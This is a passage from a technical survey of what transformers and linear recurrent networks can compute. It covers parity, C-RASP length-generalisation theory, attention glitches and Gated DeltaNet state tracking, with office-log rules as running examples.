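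Hahn's second result is about *hard attention*, an idealised version in which each head (one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer) takes its value from the single highest-scoring position. Such a network cannot compute parity on long strings, whatever its weights and activation functions. Someone who knows the network can fix, say, 10% of a long string's symbols so that nearly every head attends to them. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Flipping any of the other unfixed bits changes the parity but not the output. By the same argument, the network cannot recognise the language of correctly nested brackets.

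A network with hard attention can easily check a rule that bans some kind of event. A single head can search the log for the forbidden event, and the network rejects the log if the head finds one. The automaton for such a ban has two states, just like the automaton for parity, but parity is harder because no small set of symbols determines the answer.

Hahn warned against reading too much into these results for real systems. For any maximum length, one can build a transformer that recognises parity perfectly up to that length. The theorems show that the number of heads or layers, or the size of the weights, must grow with the maximum length.

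### A transformer that computes parity

The result for soft attention, the ordinary averaging kind, limits a network's confidence, not its accuracy. A network that gives "odd" a probability of 50.001% whenever the answer is odd, and 49.999% whenever it is even, is always right. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used this difference between confidence and accuracy to construct a two-layer transformer that recognises parity at every length.

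For example, the string 0110100 has three 1s. The network adds a marker at the front, so there are eight positions, numbered 0 to 7.

1. The first attention layer averages over all positions and finds that the share of 1s is 3/8.
2. Each position i has i/8 as part of its positional encoding. A small network at each position compares this number with 3/8, and only position 3 finds a match. It writes down 1/8, and all the others write 0.
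3. The positional encoding also includes a signal that alternates between +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions. The head that favours odd positions picks up more of the mark at position 3, so the answer is "odd".

The comparison in the second step uses an exact formula. With k for the number of 1s, position i computes

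[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n,

which equals 1/n when i = k and 0 at every other whole number. The network never has to divide the count by two. It uses the positions as a ruler on which the odd and even numbers are already marked.

Chiang and Cholak implemented the network, and it made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. But its confidence shrinks on longer strings, as Hahn's result predicts. With the construction's one free constant set to 1, the network assigns "odd" a probability of 50.6% for the string above and about 50.00015% for a string with 500 positions and an odd number of 1s.

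They then raised the network's confidence with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers at each position to a common size. This rescaling can magnify even a tiny difference, which violates Hahn's smoothness assumption and in theory allows the network to be as confident as desired at every length. But software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and with this constant the network's confidence still declines as strings get longer.

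The construction also has the weakness that its encoding i/n depends on the length of the string, so every position gets a new code when the string grows. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence with a three-layer network. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a four-layer version that also works when each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in a language model. Neither network needs layer normalisation. Weights that compute parity therefore exist under quite realistic conditions, but the transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on parity in the usual way did not learn it.

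### Why training rarely finds such a solution

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the difficulty to the rule's sensitivity. A rule's *average sensitivity* at length n is the number of symbols in a string that would each reverse the answer if changed, averaged over all strings of that length. Butoi and colleagues later related their own results to sensitivity.

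| Rule | Average sensitivity at n = 500 |
|---|---|
| The number of 1s is even | 500 |
| There are more 1s than 0s | About 18 |
| The first symbol is 1 | 1 |

Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error. A good solution is easy to reach when the error stays low across a broad range of similar weights. A *sharp minimum* is a low-error solution that is harder to reach, and even slight changes to its weights raise the error steeply.

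Hahn and Rofin proved that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive rule on long strings, tiny changes to its weights always cause large changes in its output. They coded the two answers as +1 and −1 and measured the average squared change in the output after a tiny random change to all the weights except the positional encodings. For long strings, this average is at least about the rule's average sensitivity divided by the string length n, minus a term that is very small in wide networks. For parity, the ratio of average sensitivity to n is 1 at every length, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. For the other two rules in the table, the ratio falls towards 0 as strings get longer, so the theorem does not imply that they have this problem.

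A transformer can respond strongly to every symbol in a long string only if its weights are large or layer normalisation greatly magnifies tiny differences. A small change to the weights disrupts that magnification. This explains why parity is so hard to generalise to longer strings. Even if training came very close to a solution that works at every length, the small remaining deviation would cause errors on long enough strings.

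Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit the theory. They trained transformers on strings of fixed lengths from 4 to 30, and the minima for parity became steadily sharper with length. For the less sensitive rules, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. In 39 successful runs on parity at length 25, sharpness jumped just as the error dropped to zero.

In another test, transformers were trained on part of the data for random rules over 10-bit strings and then filled in the rest. The completed rules were less sensitive than the true ones, and the effect was stronger with less training data. This suggests that the output of a transformer that has seen few examples of a policy will tend to depend on fewer details than the policy requires.

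The theorem describes the error landscape but does not prove what path training will take through it. It also covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas in language models a position cannot attend to later ones. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) adds a more mechanical explanation. A network that counts the 1s and then computes whether the count is odd has to approximate a function that alternately rises and falls with each additional 1, which makes the error landscape curve more sharply.

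Some dilution problems are easier to fix. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers could have trouble on longer strings even when the task was only to check whether the first symbol is 1, because attention to that symbol weakened as the string grew. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the string's length, fixed this. Hahn and Rofin's analysis implies that the same change, at least in the first layer, does not make parity easier.

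### Shortcuts that work up to a given length

Networks can still learn parity and much harder rules when the input length is fixed. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to follow 19 finite-state systems through 100 updates. During training, the networks received the correct state after every update. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every system, including the S5 word problem, although 16 layers are too few to carry out 100 updates one at a time.

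Liu and colleagues call a solution a *shortcut* if its depth grows more slowly than the number of updates. They proved that a transformer can represent a shortcut for every finite automaton by combining updates in pairs, as in the diagram above. Its depth is then proportional to the logarithm of the number of updates.

Solvable systems, which include the approval and audit rules, can be built from flip-flops and wrap-around counters, each of which one layer can handle. The number of layers needed therefore depends on the number of states and does not grow with input length. For systems that are not solvable, such as the duty roster, Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer of constant depth, log precision and reasonable width works at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

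The audit rule shows how a shortcut can break. To find out whether an audit is due, attention can count the refunds in a single step, and the feedforward part of the layer can convert the count into a remainder. But the usual activation functions do not repeat themselves the way remainders do, so the network in effect has to store the answer for each count. If the training logs contain at most 40 refunds, it has learned this table:

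```
refunds       0   1   2   3   4   5   ...   39   40   41
remainder     0   1   2   0   1   2   ...    0    1    ?
```

Training doesn't determine what the network will do with 41. A finite automaton avoids this problem because it stores only the current remainder, not the total.

A log of ordinary length can also cause this failure. Liu and colleagues trained networks to compute parity on strings of 100 symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so nearly all the strings had between 35 and 65 ones. The networks were less accurate when tested on strings of the same length with unusually many or few ones. A case file of normal length could cause the same problem if it contained an unusually large number of refunds.

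The transformers' accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings, while the LSTMs' stayed perfect. Shifting the position numbers at random during training, so that training covered the later positions, reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. The LSTMs were also more robust when the researchers hid some of the intermediate states during training on the S5 word problem.

These results fit the count-and-convert explanation, but Liu and colleagues do not claim to show that the networks use exactly the methods in their proofs. The clearest match came from a simpler system, a walker who moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end. Some of the trained attention heads located the walker's most recent contact with a wall, as the two-layer solution in their proof does.

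### Precision, attention and the size of the network

Liu and colleagues' construction computes parity with one layer by letting the feedforward network grow with the string's length, n. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves that one layer is not enough if the feedforward network's size is fixed, because the transformer's average sensitivity then grows only slightly faster than the square root of n, while parity requires n. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) shows that when the final step is a ratio of polynomials, the number of heads multiplied by the degree of the polynomials has to grow in proportion to n.

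Numerical precision matters just as much. In the common 16-bit half-precision format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/2,048 apart. In strings of more than 2,048 symbols, some different counts of 1s therefore round to the same average, and no later layer can distinguish those counts using only the average. By contrast, early proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine assumed unlimited precision and many steps of written output.

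The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. All the results are for a single pass and for strings of unlimited length.

| Assumptions | What the transformer can do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention to a single position | Cannot recognise parity | Hahn |
| Soft attention, exact numbers, two layers, positions encoded as i/n | Recognises parity | Chiang and Cholak |
| Soft attention, one layer, feedforward network of fixed size | Cannot recognise parity | *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* |
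| Soft attention, fixed number of bits throughout | Write-once rules only | *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* |
| Soft attention, extra precision only for averaging | Some overwriting rules, but no wrap-around counters | *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* |
| Hard attention that averages over ties, log precision | All soluble rules, and no others if TC0 and NC1 differ | *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* |

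Under the fourth set of assumptions, a transformer can follow the refund rule but not the approval rule. Under the last set, it can follow both of these and the audit rule, but probably not the duty roster. The fifth set corresponds to C-RASP, a small programming language researchers use to predict which rules transformers will carry over to longer inputs. Nobody yet knows whether transformers with soft attention and log precision, the variant closest to Merrill and Sabharwal's bound, can handle every soluble rule.

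The restriction to write-once rules in the fourth row assumes a particular form of rounding. If the computer instead adds standard floating-point numbers from left to right, a transformer with a fixed number of bits can also recognise some of the overwriting rules.

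## Which rules transformers carry over to longer inputs

As parity shows, knowing what a transformer can express is not enough to predict how a trained one will handle longer inputs. Since 2023, researchers have made better predictions by trying to write the rule as a short program that uses only operations that are simple for a transformer.

### The RASP-L conjecture

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language for transformers. A RASP program has no loops or branches. Each line computes a value at every position in the string, either from other values at the same position or through a simplified form of attention. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) restricts RASP to a smaller language called RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable".

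RASP-L programs can use only small whole numbers. They can check which of two positions comes first or move one step left or right, but they cannot halve a position number to find the middle of a list. A network might learn such arithmetic for 20 positions, but the encodings of those positions don't determine how it should continue at position 50.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can do the task at every length, the task has a simple RASP-L program, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs. The conjecture is based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. The researchers tested the conjecture on seven tasks.

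| Task | Simple RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most common symbol | Yes | Perfect at 10 or more symbols past the training length |
| Copy a list without repeats | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort a list | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
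| Copy a string made of two symbols | None found | Failure |
| Add decimal numbers | None found | No better than chance from 5 symbols past the training length |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance from 5 symbols past the training length |

Transformers needed varied training data even for easy tasks. Those trained to count on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all. For addition, the length of carry chains also had to vary. Randomly chosen numbers seldom produce long chains, such as the three carries in 381 + 619, and networks trained on random numbers failed on long chains even when labels marked which digits to add together. They succeeded after Zhou and colleagues made chains of every length equally common in training.

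*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. A small transformer might find the program by chance, but a large one starts with a chaotic mixture of many computations, and training has to find something in it to improve. Zhou and colleagues offer RASP-L as a predictor and do not claim that trained weights resemble the program. A more basic difficulty is that they never defined RASP-L completely, so when nobody has found a program for a task, it is hard to prove that none exists.

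### Rules as counting programs

A program in C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, can count the positions so far at which some condition holds. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Each line may use only the lines before it. The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the string's last position.

The rule "more a's than b's" takes three lines:

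```
A       :=  number of a's so far
B       :=  number of b's so far
ACCEPT  :=  A > B
```

Evenly spread attention gives a transformer shares instead of counts, but that is enough here, because the larger share belongs to the larger count.

Balanced brackets of a single type need a count of positions where another count went wrong:

```
OPEN    :=  number of ( so far
CLOSE   :=  number of ) so far
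BAD     :=  CLOSE > OPEN
FAULTS  :=  number of positions so far where BAD is true
ACCEPT  :=  FAULTS = 0  and  OPEN = CLOSE
```

The string below has three brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because the fifth symbol closes a bracket that nobody opened.

```
symbol     (    (    )    )    )    (
OPEN       1    2    2    2    2    3
CLOSE      0    0    1    2    3    3
BAD        no   no   no   no   yes  no
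FAULTS     0    0    0    0    1    1
```

The same program checks nested authorisations of one type to any depth, although no finite automaton can do that.

An attempt at parity begins just as easily, by counting the 1s:

```
ONES    :=  number of 1s so far
ACCEPT  :=  ONES = 0  or  ONES = 2  or  ONES = 4
```

This gives the right answer until a string has six 1s. Adding another clause moves the failure to eight, and because a program has finite length, some even number is always missing. C-RASP also forbids marking every second 1 with a line such as "MARK is true if this is a 1 and the previous 1 has no mark", because that line refers to itself. Avoiding the self-reference by writing out each step would take a new line for every 1 in the string.

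Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that no cleverer program would avoid these failures, even in an extended C-RASP with two kinds of positional test. *Periodic* tests check, for example, whether a position is odd or even, and *local* tests check symbols a fixed distance back. With a periodic test, a program can check whether a log has an even number of entries by testing whether the last entry's position is even. It still cannot check whether the log has an even number of refunds, which may occur anywhere.

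### The theorem of Huang and colleagues

Suppose a learner sees every correct answer up to some length and always picks one of the simplest transformers that reproduce them. Huang and colleagues proved that if the rule has a C-RASP program, this learner also gets strings of twice the training length right once the training strings are long enough.

The precise version describes the learner as follows.

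1. For each n, the candidates are transformers that can read up to n symbols. Their weights have a finite number of bits. Positional encodings may affect the computation only through the distances between positions, so the same calculation works wherever a task starts in a longer text.
2. The learner keeps the candidates that give the right output on every string of length up to n/2.
3. It gives each of these a complexity score, called the *regulariser*, and chooses a transformer Tₙ whose score is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

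The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights and some measures of the matrices' complexity. It also includes the sum of (p₁ᵀKᵀQpⱼ)² over all layers, heads and positions j, where pⱼ is the encoding of position j, and K and Q are the matrices that produce keys and queries. This sum measures how much attention depends on position alone. Keeping it small discourages accidental attention across distances that never occurred in training.

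A longer context needs more positional encodings, so no ordinary transformer of this kind can handle every length. Huang and colleagues therefore define a *limit transformer*, an untrained mathematical object that accepts strings of any length. It stores its parameters with finitely many bits and adds a term φ(j, i) to the attention score between positions j and i. A limit transformer is periodic if its positional encodings repeat after a fixed number of positions. It is local if φ depends only on the distance between j and i and is zero beyond some fixed distance.

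The theorem states that two things are equivalent for any function f:

- A periodic and local limit transformer computes f at every length.
- The scores of the learner's choices T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on stay below a fixed bound, and there is a length N₀ such that for every n above N₀, Tₙ computes f correctly on all strings of length up to n.

The proof resembles Gold's argument about a learner that tries rules in a fixed order. A bound on the score leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong one fails on some string, so once the training data include all those strings, only correct algorithms remain.

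Huang and colleagues also show how to turn any C-RASP program with periodic and local tests into such a limit transformer. Whether every such limit transformer can be turned into a C-RASP program is unknown, so a program is enough for the guarantee but may not be necessary. If no suitable limit transformer exists, the network may still succeed at twice the training length, but it will fail once the test strings are long enough compared with the training strings.

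### Tests of the prediction

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 regular languages and 8 algorithmic tasks, most of them similar to tasks used by Zhou and colleagues. The training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the longest test strings had 101 to 150. A string counted as correct only if the network's output was right at every step.

The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 regular languages and proved that the other 4 have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the 4. Results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the prediction. When a program used no positional tests, a transformer without positional encoding succeeded too. The researchers chose network sizes and training settings partly by performance on strings of up to 100 symbols, so only the longest group of strings tested the prediction independently of those choices.

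One could not have predicted these results from circuit classes. All 25 tasks are in TC0, so the bound on fixed-depth transformers rules out none of them. AC0 is no better a predictor, because it contains the language of strings that end in b, which C-RASP cannot express if filler symbols may follow the b, and excludes Majority, which transformers learn well.

### Finding the latest write

Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP has no program for the approval rule, with or without positional tests, even though the rule seems well suited to attention. Their proof uses a simplified version in which the last symbol other than a filler e must be b. Counts show how many times a clerk chose manual and automatic approval, but not which came last. Local tests reach back only a fixed distance, and the filler can be longer than that.

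The difficulty would disappear if the log recorded a setting only when it changed. If the first entry were "manual", manual approval would be in force exactly when "manual" entries outnumbered "automatic" ones, which a C-RASP program can check.

Liu and colleagues measured how often trained transformers make this kind of mistake on strings of 512 symbols, made up of instructions and bits. In training, 10% of the instructions were writes, 10% were reads and 80% were instructions to ignore the next bit. The test strings were the same length but had different mixes. In sparse strings, 98% of the instructions were "ignore", so the latest write was typically about ten times as far back as in training. In dense strings, only 10% were "ignore", so the latest write was close but followed many others that the network could mistake for it.

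Transformers that seemed perfect on the training mix made scattered errors on both kinds of test string. Liu and colleagues call these errors *attention glitches*. The error rate varied widely between random seeds and even within a single training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on one-twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

The researchers trained 10,625 transformers in search of a remedy.

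| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| More ordinary data, longer training or larger networks | Some reduction |
| A training penalty for spreading attention widely | About ten times fewer errors, but never reliably zero |
| Training on sparse and dense strings as well | No detected errors in 6 of 25 runs |

Each test covered more than 300,000 predictions, so a run without errors probably has a true error rate below about 1 in 100,000. But 19 of the 25 runs with the best remedy still made mistakes, and that remedy requires knowing in advance which unusual mixes will occur.

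The two kinds of test string seem to cause different failures. On sparse strings, attention to the one relevant write can become diluted, as Hahn's analysis predicts. On dense strings, the network has to select the latest of many writes, and small errors in weighing their positions can make it select the wrong one. Sharper attention does not solve this, as Liu and colleagues found networks that concentrated their attention on an early write instead of the latest.

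This fault is hard to catch with spot checks because the checker applies the approval rule correctly to many files before using an outdated setting in one.

### Copying strings with repeated parts

A transformer can copy a list of any length, if no symbol in it repeats, by using an *induction head*, a pattern of attention that finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and looks at the symbol after it. If the list is 7 3 9 4 and the network has just written 3, it finds the 3 in the original and writes 9.

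A network can copy a list by finding the symbol it just wrote in the input and writing the symbol that follows it. With the list 7 3 7 4, this method fails after the network writes a 7, because one 7 is followed by a 3 and the other by a 4. Matching the last two symbols helps until a pair repeats, and longer lists eventually contain longer repeated sequences. The network therefore has to track its position in the list, which requires the position arithmetic that RASP-L does not allow.

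Huang and colleagues proved that no periodic and local limit transformer can copy arbitrary strings. In their argument, two clerks each hold half of a string of 2N symbols. If such a transformer processes the string, the first clerk can send the second a message of only C log N bits, where C is a constant that depends on the network, and the second can then work out everything the network computes on the second half. This short message is enough because attention in a limit transformer depends on which symbols occur, on a fixed neighbourhood or on a repeating pattern. The positions in the first half therefore fall into a fixed number of groups, and the first clerk only needs to send a total for each group.

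Checking whether the second half of a string repeats the first requires a much longer message. If the string uses a two-letter alphabet and each half is N letters long, the first clerk would have to send N bits. Doubling N doubles that requirement but adds only a fixed number of bits to the permitted message, so the permitted message is too short once the string is long enough. The same argument rules out adding numbers with any number of digits.

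The office rule that a report must repeat a submitted list exactly is therefore easy for a transformer to extend to longer lists of unique case numbers, but not to longer lists of payment amounts, many of them identical. Delétang and colleagues' transformer did perfectly copy strings built from only two letters when it could read back its answer. The results may differ because Delétang and colleagues tried several positional encodings, whereas the theorem covers only transformers that learn one vector per position or have no positional encoding.

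### Deciding whether a rule has a program

Until 2026, researchers had to write a program or a custom proof to determine whether a regular language was in C-RASP. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give a procedure that decides this for any regular language. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the language's *syntactic monoid*, the set of different effects that input strings can have on the language's smallest automaton.

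The refund rule has three such effects and the duty roster has 120. A machine can have many more effects than states, up to ten billion for a machine with ten states. The test should still be practical for most office rules, provided someone has first written the rule as an automaton.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues show that the regular languages in C-RASP are those that cascades of bracket checkers can recognise, where each checker has a fixed maximum depth. Krohn and Rhodes built finite-state machines from flip-flops and permutation groups, but C-RASP contains neither. The procedure from Yang, Veseli and colleagues tries to break a rule into bracket checkers and stops when it succeeds or can make no further progress.

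They also give a simpler test that every regular language in C-RASP passes, although some languages outside C-RASP pass too. To pass, a rule must be aperiodic, which excludes the audit rule and the duty roster. It also cannot have two different updates that each overwrite the other, which excludes the approval rule. Of the four regular office rules, only the refund rule has a C-RASP program.

The overwriting can be hard to spot. The language (ab + bbaa)\*, which contains all strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, is in C-RASP, but the very similar (ab + aabb)\* is not. A checker for the second language may be partway through a block, having read either a or aab. Whichever it has read, reading ba next leaves it just after an opening a, and reading baab instead leaves it just after aab. The strings ba and baab therefore act like two writes to a flip-flop.

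Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested the prediction on 125 regular languages. They trained small transformers without positional encoding to output the automaton's state after every symbol, using strings of up to 50 symbols. In tests of up to 500 symbols, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but collapsed soon after 50 symbols on the others. The pattern held with ten times as much training data, and also in a test on more complicated languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

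The researchers chose each network's settings by its accuracy on the longest test strings and tried up to 1,000 random seeds to find five that were perfect at the training lengths. The results therefore show that training can find good solutions for one group of languages and apparently cannot for the other, but not how often a single training run succeeds.

### How long the training strings must be

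Huang and colleagues' theorem shows that some training length N₀ is enough but gives no way to calculate it. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can take the size of a C-RASP program and return a training length that is always sufficient, even for programs with only two levels of counting, such as the bracket program above.

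The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether an equation such as x² + y² = z³ has a solution in whole numbers. By 1970, mathematicians had proved that no such method exists. C-RASP programs can express these equations by using the number of times each letter occurs as the value of an unknown. For instance, a program can enforce x × y = z by checking that a string contains y blocks of x letters each. The program then accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. A computable training length would limit how far one had to search for such a string, and that would solve Hilbert's problem.

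This rules out a universal formula for the training length that guarantees a rule will carry over to longer inputs, though a particular rule may not need enormous training strings. Chen and colleagues had already found bounds for programs with one level of counting and for some with two.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also found a bound on the sufficient training length for C-RASP₊, a restricted version of C-RASP in which programs can count up to fixed thresholds but cannot subtract one count from another. C-RASP₊ matches transformers that round to a fixed number of bits throughout, including inside attention. These transformers cannot check whether an input has more a's than b's. The bound is exponential in the size of the program, which often makes the guarantee useless in practice, and no smaller bound works in general. For example, if a policy applies from the 1,048,576th refund, the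 threshold takes only about 20 bits to write down, but no log with fewer refunds triggers the policy.

In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) improved the bound by measuring the length of strings in compressed form. For example, a log with one verification followed by a million ordinary events can be compressed to "v, then o a million times". They proved that if two C-RASP₊ programs give different outputs on any string, they also do so on one whose compressed description is polynomially long in the size of the programs. The same holds for programs with one level of counting.

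This reduces the number of training examples needed from doubly exponential to exponential. It also suggests writing long test cases as logs in which short patterns repeat many times. The guarantee still requires training on every string with a short enough description, and the learner must choose among programs of limited size.

Program size also explains why transformers do poorly on parity with a limit on the number of 1s. This rule is in C-RASP, since a program can list every permitted even number, so the theory predicts success. But Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the list grows in proportion to the limit, whereas a threshold of k takes only about log k symbols to write. They trained four-layer transformers on three rules, with k between 2 and 64, and tested them on strings up to three times as long as those in training.

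| Rule | Program size grows with | Lowest accuracy on the longest strings | Accuracy at k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than k a's | log k | 93.8% | 98.4% |
| More than k a's, and more a's than b's | log k | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| An even number of a's, at most 2k | k | 74.2% | 74.2% |

The parity score is worse than it looks, because a network that checked only the limit on a's would score at least 75%. Half of the strings were illegal, and half of those were illegal only because they had too many a's. An audit rule with a realistic cap on refunds is likely to cause the same problem, even though it technically has a program.

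### From small networks to language models

The theorem's learner has advantages over real training. It fits every string up to the training length perfectly and finds nearly the simplest transformer that does so. Real training uses only a sample of those strings and does not minimise the theorem's complexity score. Huang and colleagues argue that wide networks with standard starting weights already tend to keep position-based attention small, which would explain why the theorem's prediction still works, but they have not proved that ordinary training behaves like their learner.

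A C-RASP program is therefore a good reason to expect some generalisation, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will generalise. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues note that even successful transformers eventually get worse as strings get longer. The 93.8% in the table above was for a rule that only requires counting a's up to a threshold.

For someone deciding whether to trust a single-pass checker, finding that a rule has no C-RASP program is more useful than finding that it has one. If there is no program, the experiments described here give no reason to expect that more data of the same kind will make the checker reliable on longer inputs. Changing the log format might, as with approval settings recorded only when they change. Researchers have also applied C-RASP to written reasoning and to checking plans, where a model doesn't have to answer in one pass.

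All these experiments used small transformers, each trained from scratch on one task. The largest in Yang, Veseli and colleagues' search had 12 layers and represented each position with 256 numbers. The theory does not yet cover rotary encoding, which many language models use. Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose not to test language models because the results would depend on the wording of the prompt and the contents of the training text. They cite 2025 work by Mayank Jobanputra and colleagues suggesting that C-RASP ultimately limits pretrained models too.

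Liu and colleagues tested pretrained models with around 10 billion parameters on flip-flop tasks phrased in ordinary language. Given a few examples in the prompt, these models could do the task, unlike smaller ones. They still made occasional errors when reading the stored value, and errors became more likely as the sequences grew longer.

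## Networks with built-in memory: recurrent state, stacks and tapes

A transformer that answers in one pass has to work out the current state from the whole log. Some networks instead have a memory that they update with each new entry, as a clerk would update a note of the current state. This memory can be a fixed-size state, a stack or a tape.

### Recurrent state

The simple RNN's update, hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b), can simulate any finite automaton. The standard construction has one unit for every pair of a state and a symbol. The unit for (q, a) switches on when the automaton was in state q and then read a. U adds up the units whose pairs lead to q, W adds more input if the new symbol is a, and b sets the threshold so that both conditions must hold. Parity takes four units, and the duty roster, with 120 states and ten possible swaps, takes 1,200.

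The RNN that Delétang and colleagues trained on Parity Check seems to have learned something similar, since its hidden states fell into four clusters. When the weights are large, tanh also pushes every unit close to +1 or −1 at each step, so small errors disappear instead of building up.

But RNNs are slow to train because they must process the positions of a text one after another. *M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that solve for all the steps together by repeated approximation. These methods need a lot of memory and an unpredictable number of repetitions.

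*Linear* RNNs avoid the problem by removing tanh from the recurrence. Their update is Hₜ = AₜHₜ₋₁ + Bₜ, where the state H is usually a matrix. Two updates in a row then combine into one update of the same form:

A₂(A₁H + B₁) + B₂ = (A₂A₁)H + (A₂B₁ + B₂)

A computer can therefore combine updates in pairs, just as a circuit can combine roster swaps.

The early linear RNNs, known as state-space models, gained speed but little ability to track state. S4 uses the same matrix A at every step, and Mamba uses a diagonal matrix, which rescales each number in the state separately. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proved that both kinds stay in TC0, like transformers. With diagonal matrices, computing the product A₂A₁ only requires multiplying ordinary numbers, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth. The product is also the same in any order, while the result of a series of roster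 swaps is not. To track the roster, a linear RNN needs matrices that depend on the input and also mix the numbers in the state.

### Gated DeltaNet and the eigenvalue of −1

Gated DeltaNet, which Songlin Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses matrices of this kind:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The state S works like a lookup table. The key k is a unit vector that selects a place in the table, and v is the content to store there. The gate α, between 0 and 1, scales every entry in the table, and β controls how strongly the update acts at k. Multiplying by the identity matrix I leaves the table unchanged.

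With α = 1 and β = 1, the update replaces whatever the table held at k with v. With α = 1 and β = 0, the table doesn't change. These two updates are enough for the approval rule, with β set to 1 when a clerk changes the setting and 0 for every other event. The table holds only the latest setting, so the network doesn't have to search for it.

Parity needs a different operation. The matrix I − βkkᵀ multiplies the part of the state along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. The multipliers, 1 − β and 1, are the matrix's *eigenvalues*. In the original design, β is at most 1, so neither eigenvalue can be negative. In work presented in 2025, Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues let β rise to 2, which allows an eigenvalue of −1.

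Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, illustrate the difference with a state of two numbers and the key k = (1, −1)/√2:

```
β = 1     I − kkᵀ   =   ½  ½      averages the two numbers
                        ½  ½

β = 2     I − 2kkᵀ  =   0  1      swaps the two numbers
                        1  0
```

Let (1, 0) stand for "even" and (0, 1) for "odd". The network sets β to 0 when it reads a 0 and stores no new content. The string 1011 contains three 1s, so the right answer is "odd":

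```
symbol read             1        0        1        1
β = 2 on 1s   (1,0)   (0,1)    (0,1)    (1,0)    (0,1)    odd
β = 1 on 1s   (1,0)   (½,½)    (½,½)    (½,½)    (½,½)    lost
```

The same method works for the duty roster. If k has 1/√2 in Ana's position, −1/√2 in Ben's and 0 elsewhere, the update with β = 2 swaps Ana's and Ben's entries and leaves the rest unchanged. One layer can therefore follow any log of two-way swaps.

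Counting refunds modulo 3 turns out to be harder. Geometrically, an eigenvalue of −1 produces a reflection, and repeating the same reflection undoes it. That gives a cycle of two positions. A cycle of three takes a rotation by 120 degrees, which requires two different reflections, but a Gated DeltaNet layer makes only one per symbol. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, list how many layers are enough for different linear RNNs:

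| What the network tracks | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Complex KDA |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 |
| A count modulo 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Five objects, with any rearrangement in one step | 4 | 3 |

DeltaProduct solves the problem by making several reflections per symbol, which takes more computation. Complex KDA builds on Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a variant of Gated DeltaNet with a separate gate for each row of the table. If some of these gates can be negative, they supply the second reflection. Complex KDA runs at 96% to 97% of KDA's speed.

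### How rounding changes what a network can represent

Gated DeltaNet compares well with a transformer when both are limited to a fixed number of bits. Under that limit, a transformer may be able to follow only write-once rules.

| Version of Gated DeltaNet | Range of β | Rules it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| No negative eigenvalues | 0 to 1 | All write-once and overwriting rules, and some wrap-around counters |
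| Negative eigenvalues allowed | 0 to 2 | All four levels, including rearrangement |

The first row is a theorem from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, which credits the second row to an earlier 2026 paper. The proof of the first row uses Krohn and Rhodes's result that a cascade of flip-flops can simulate every rule at the overwriting level. The network uses one layer for each flip-flop.

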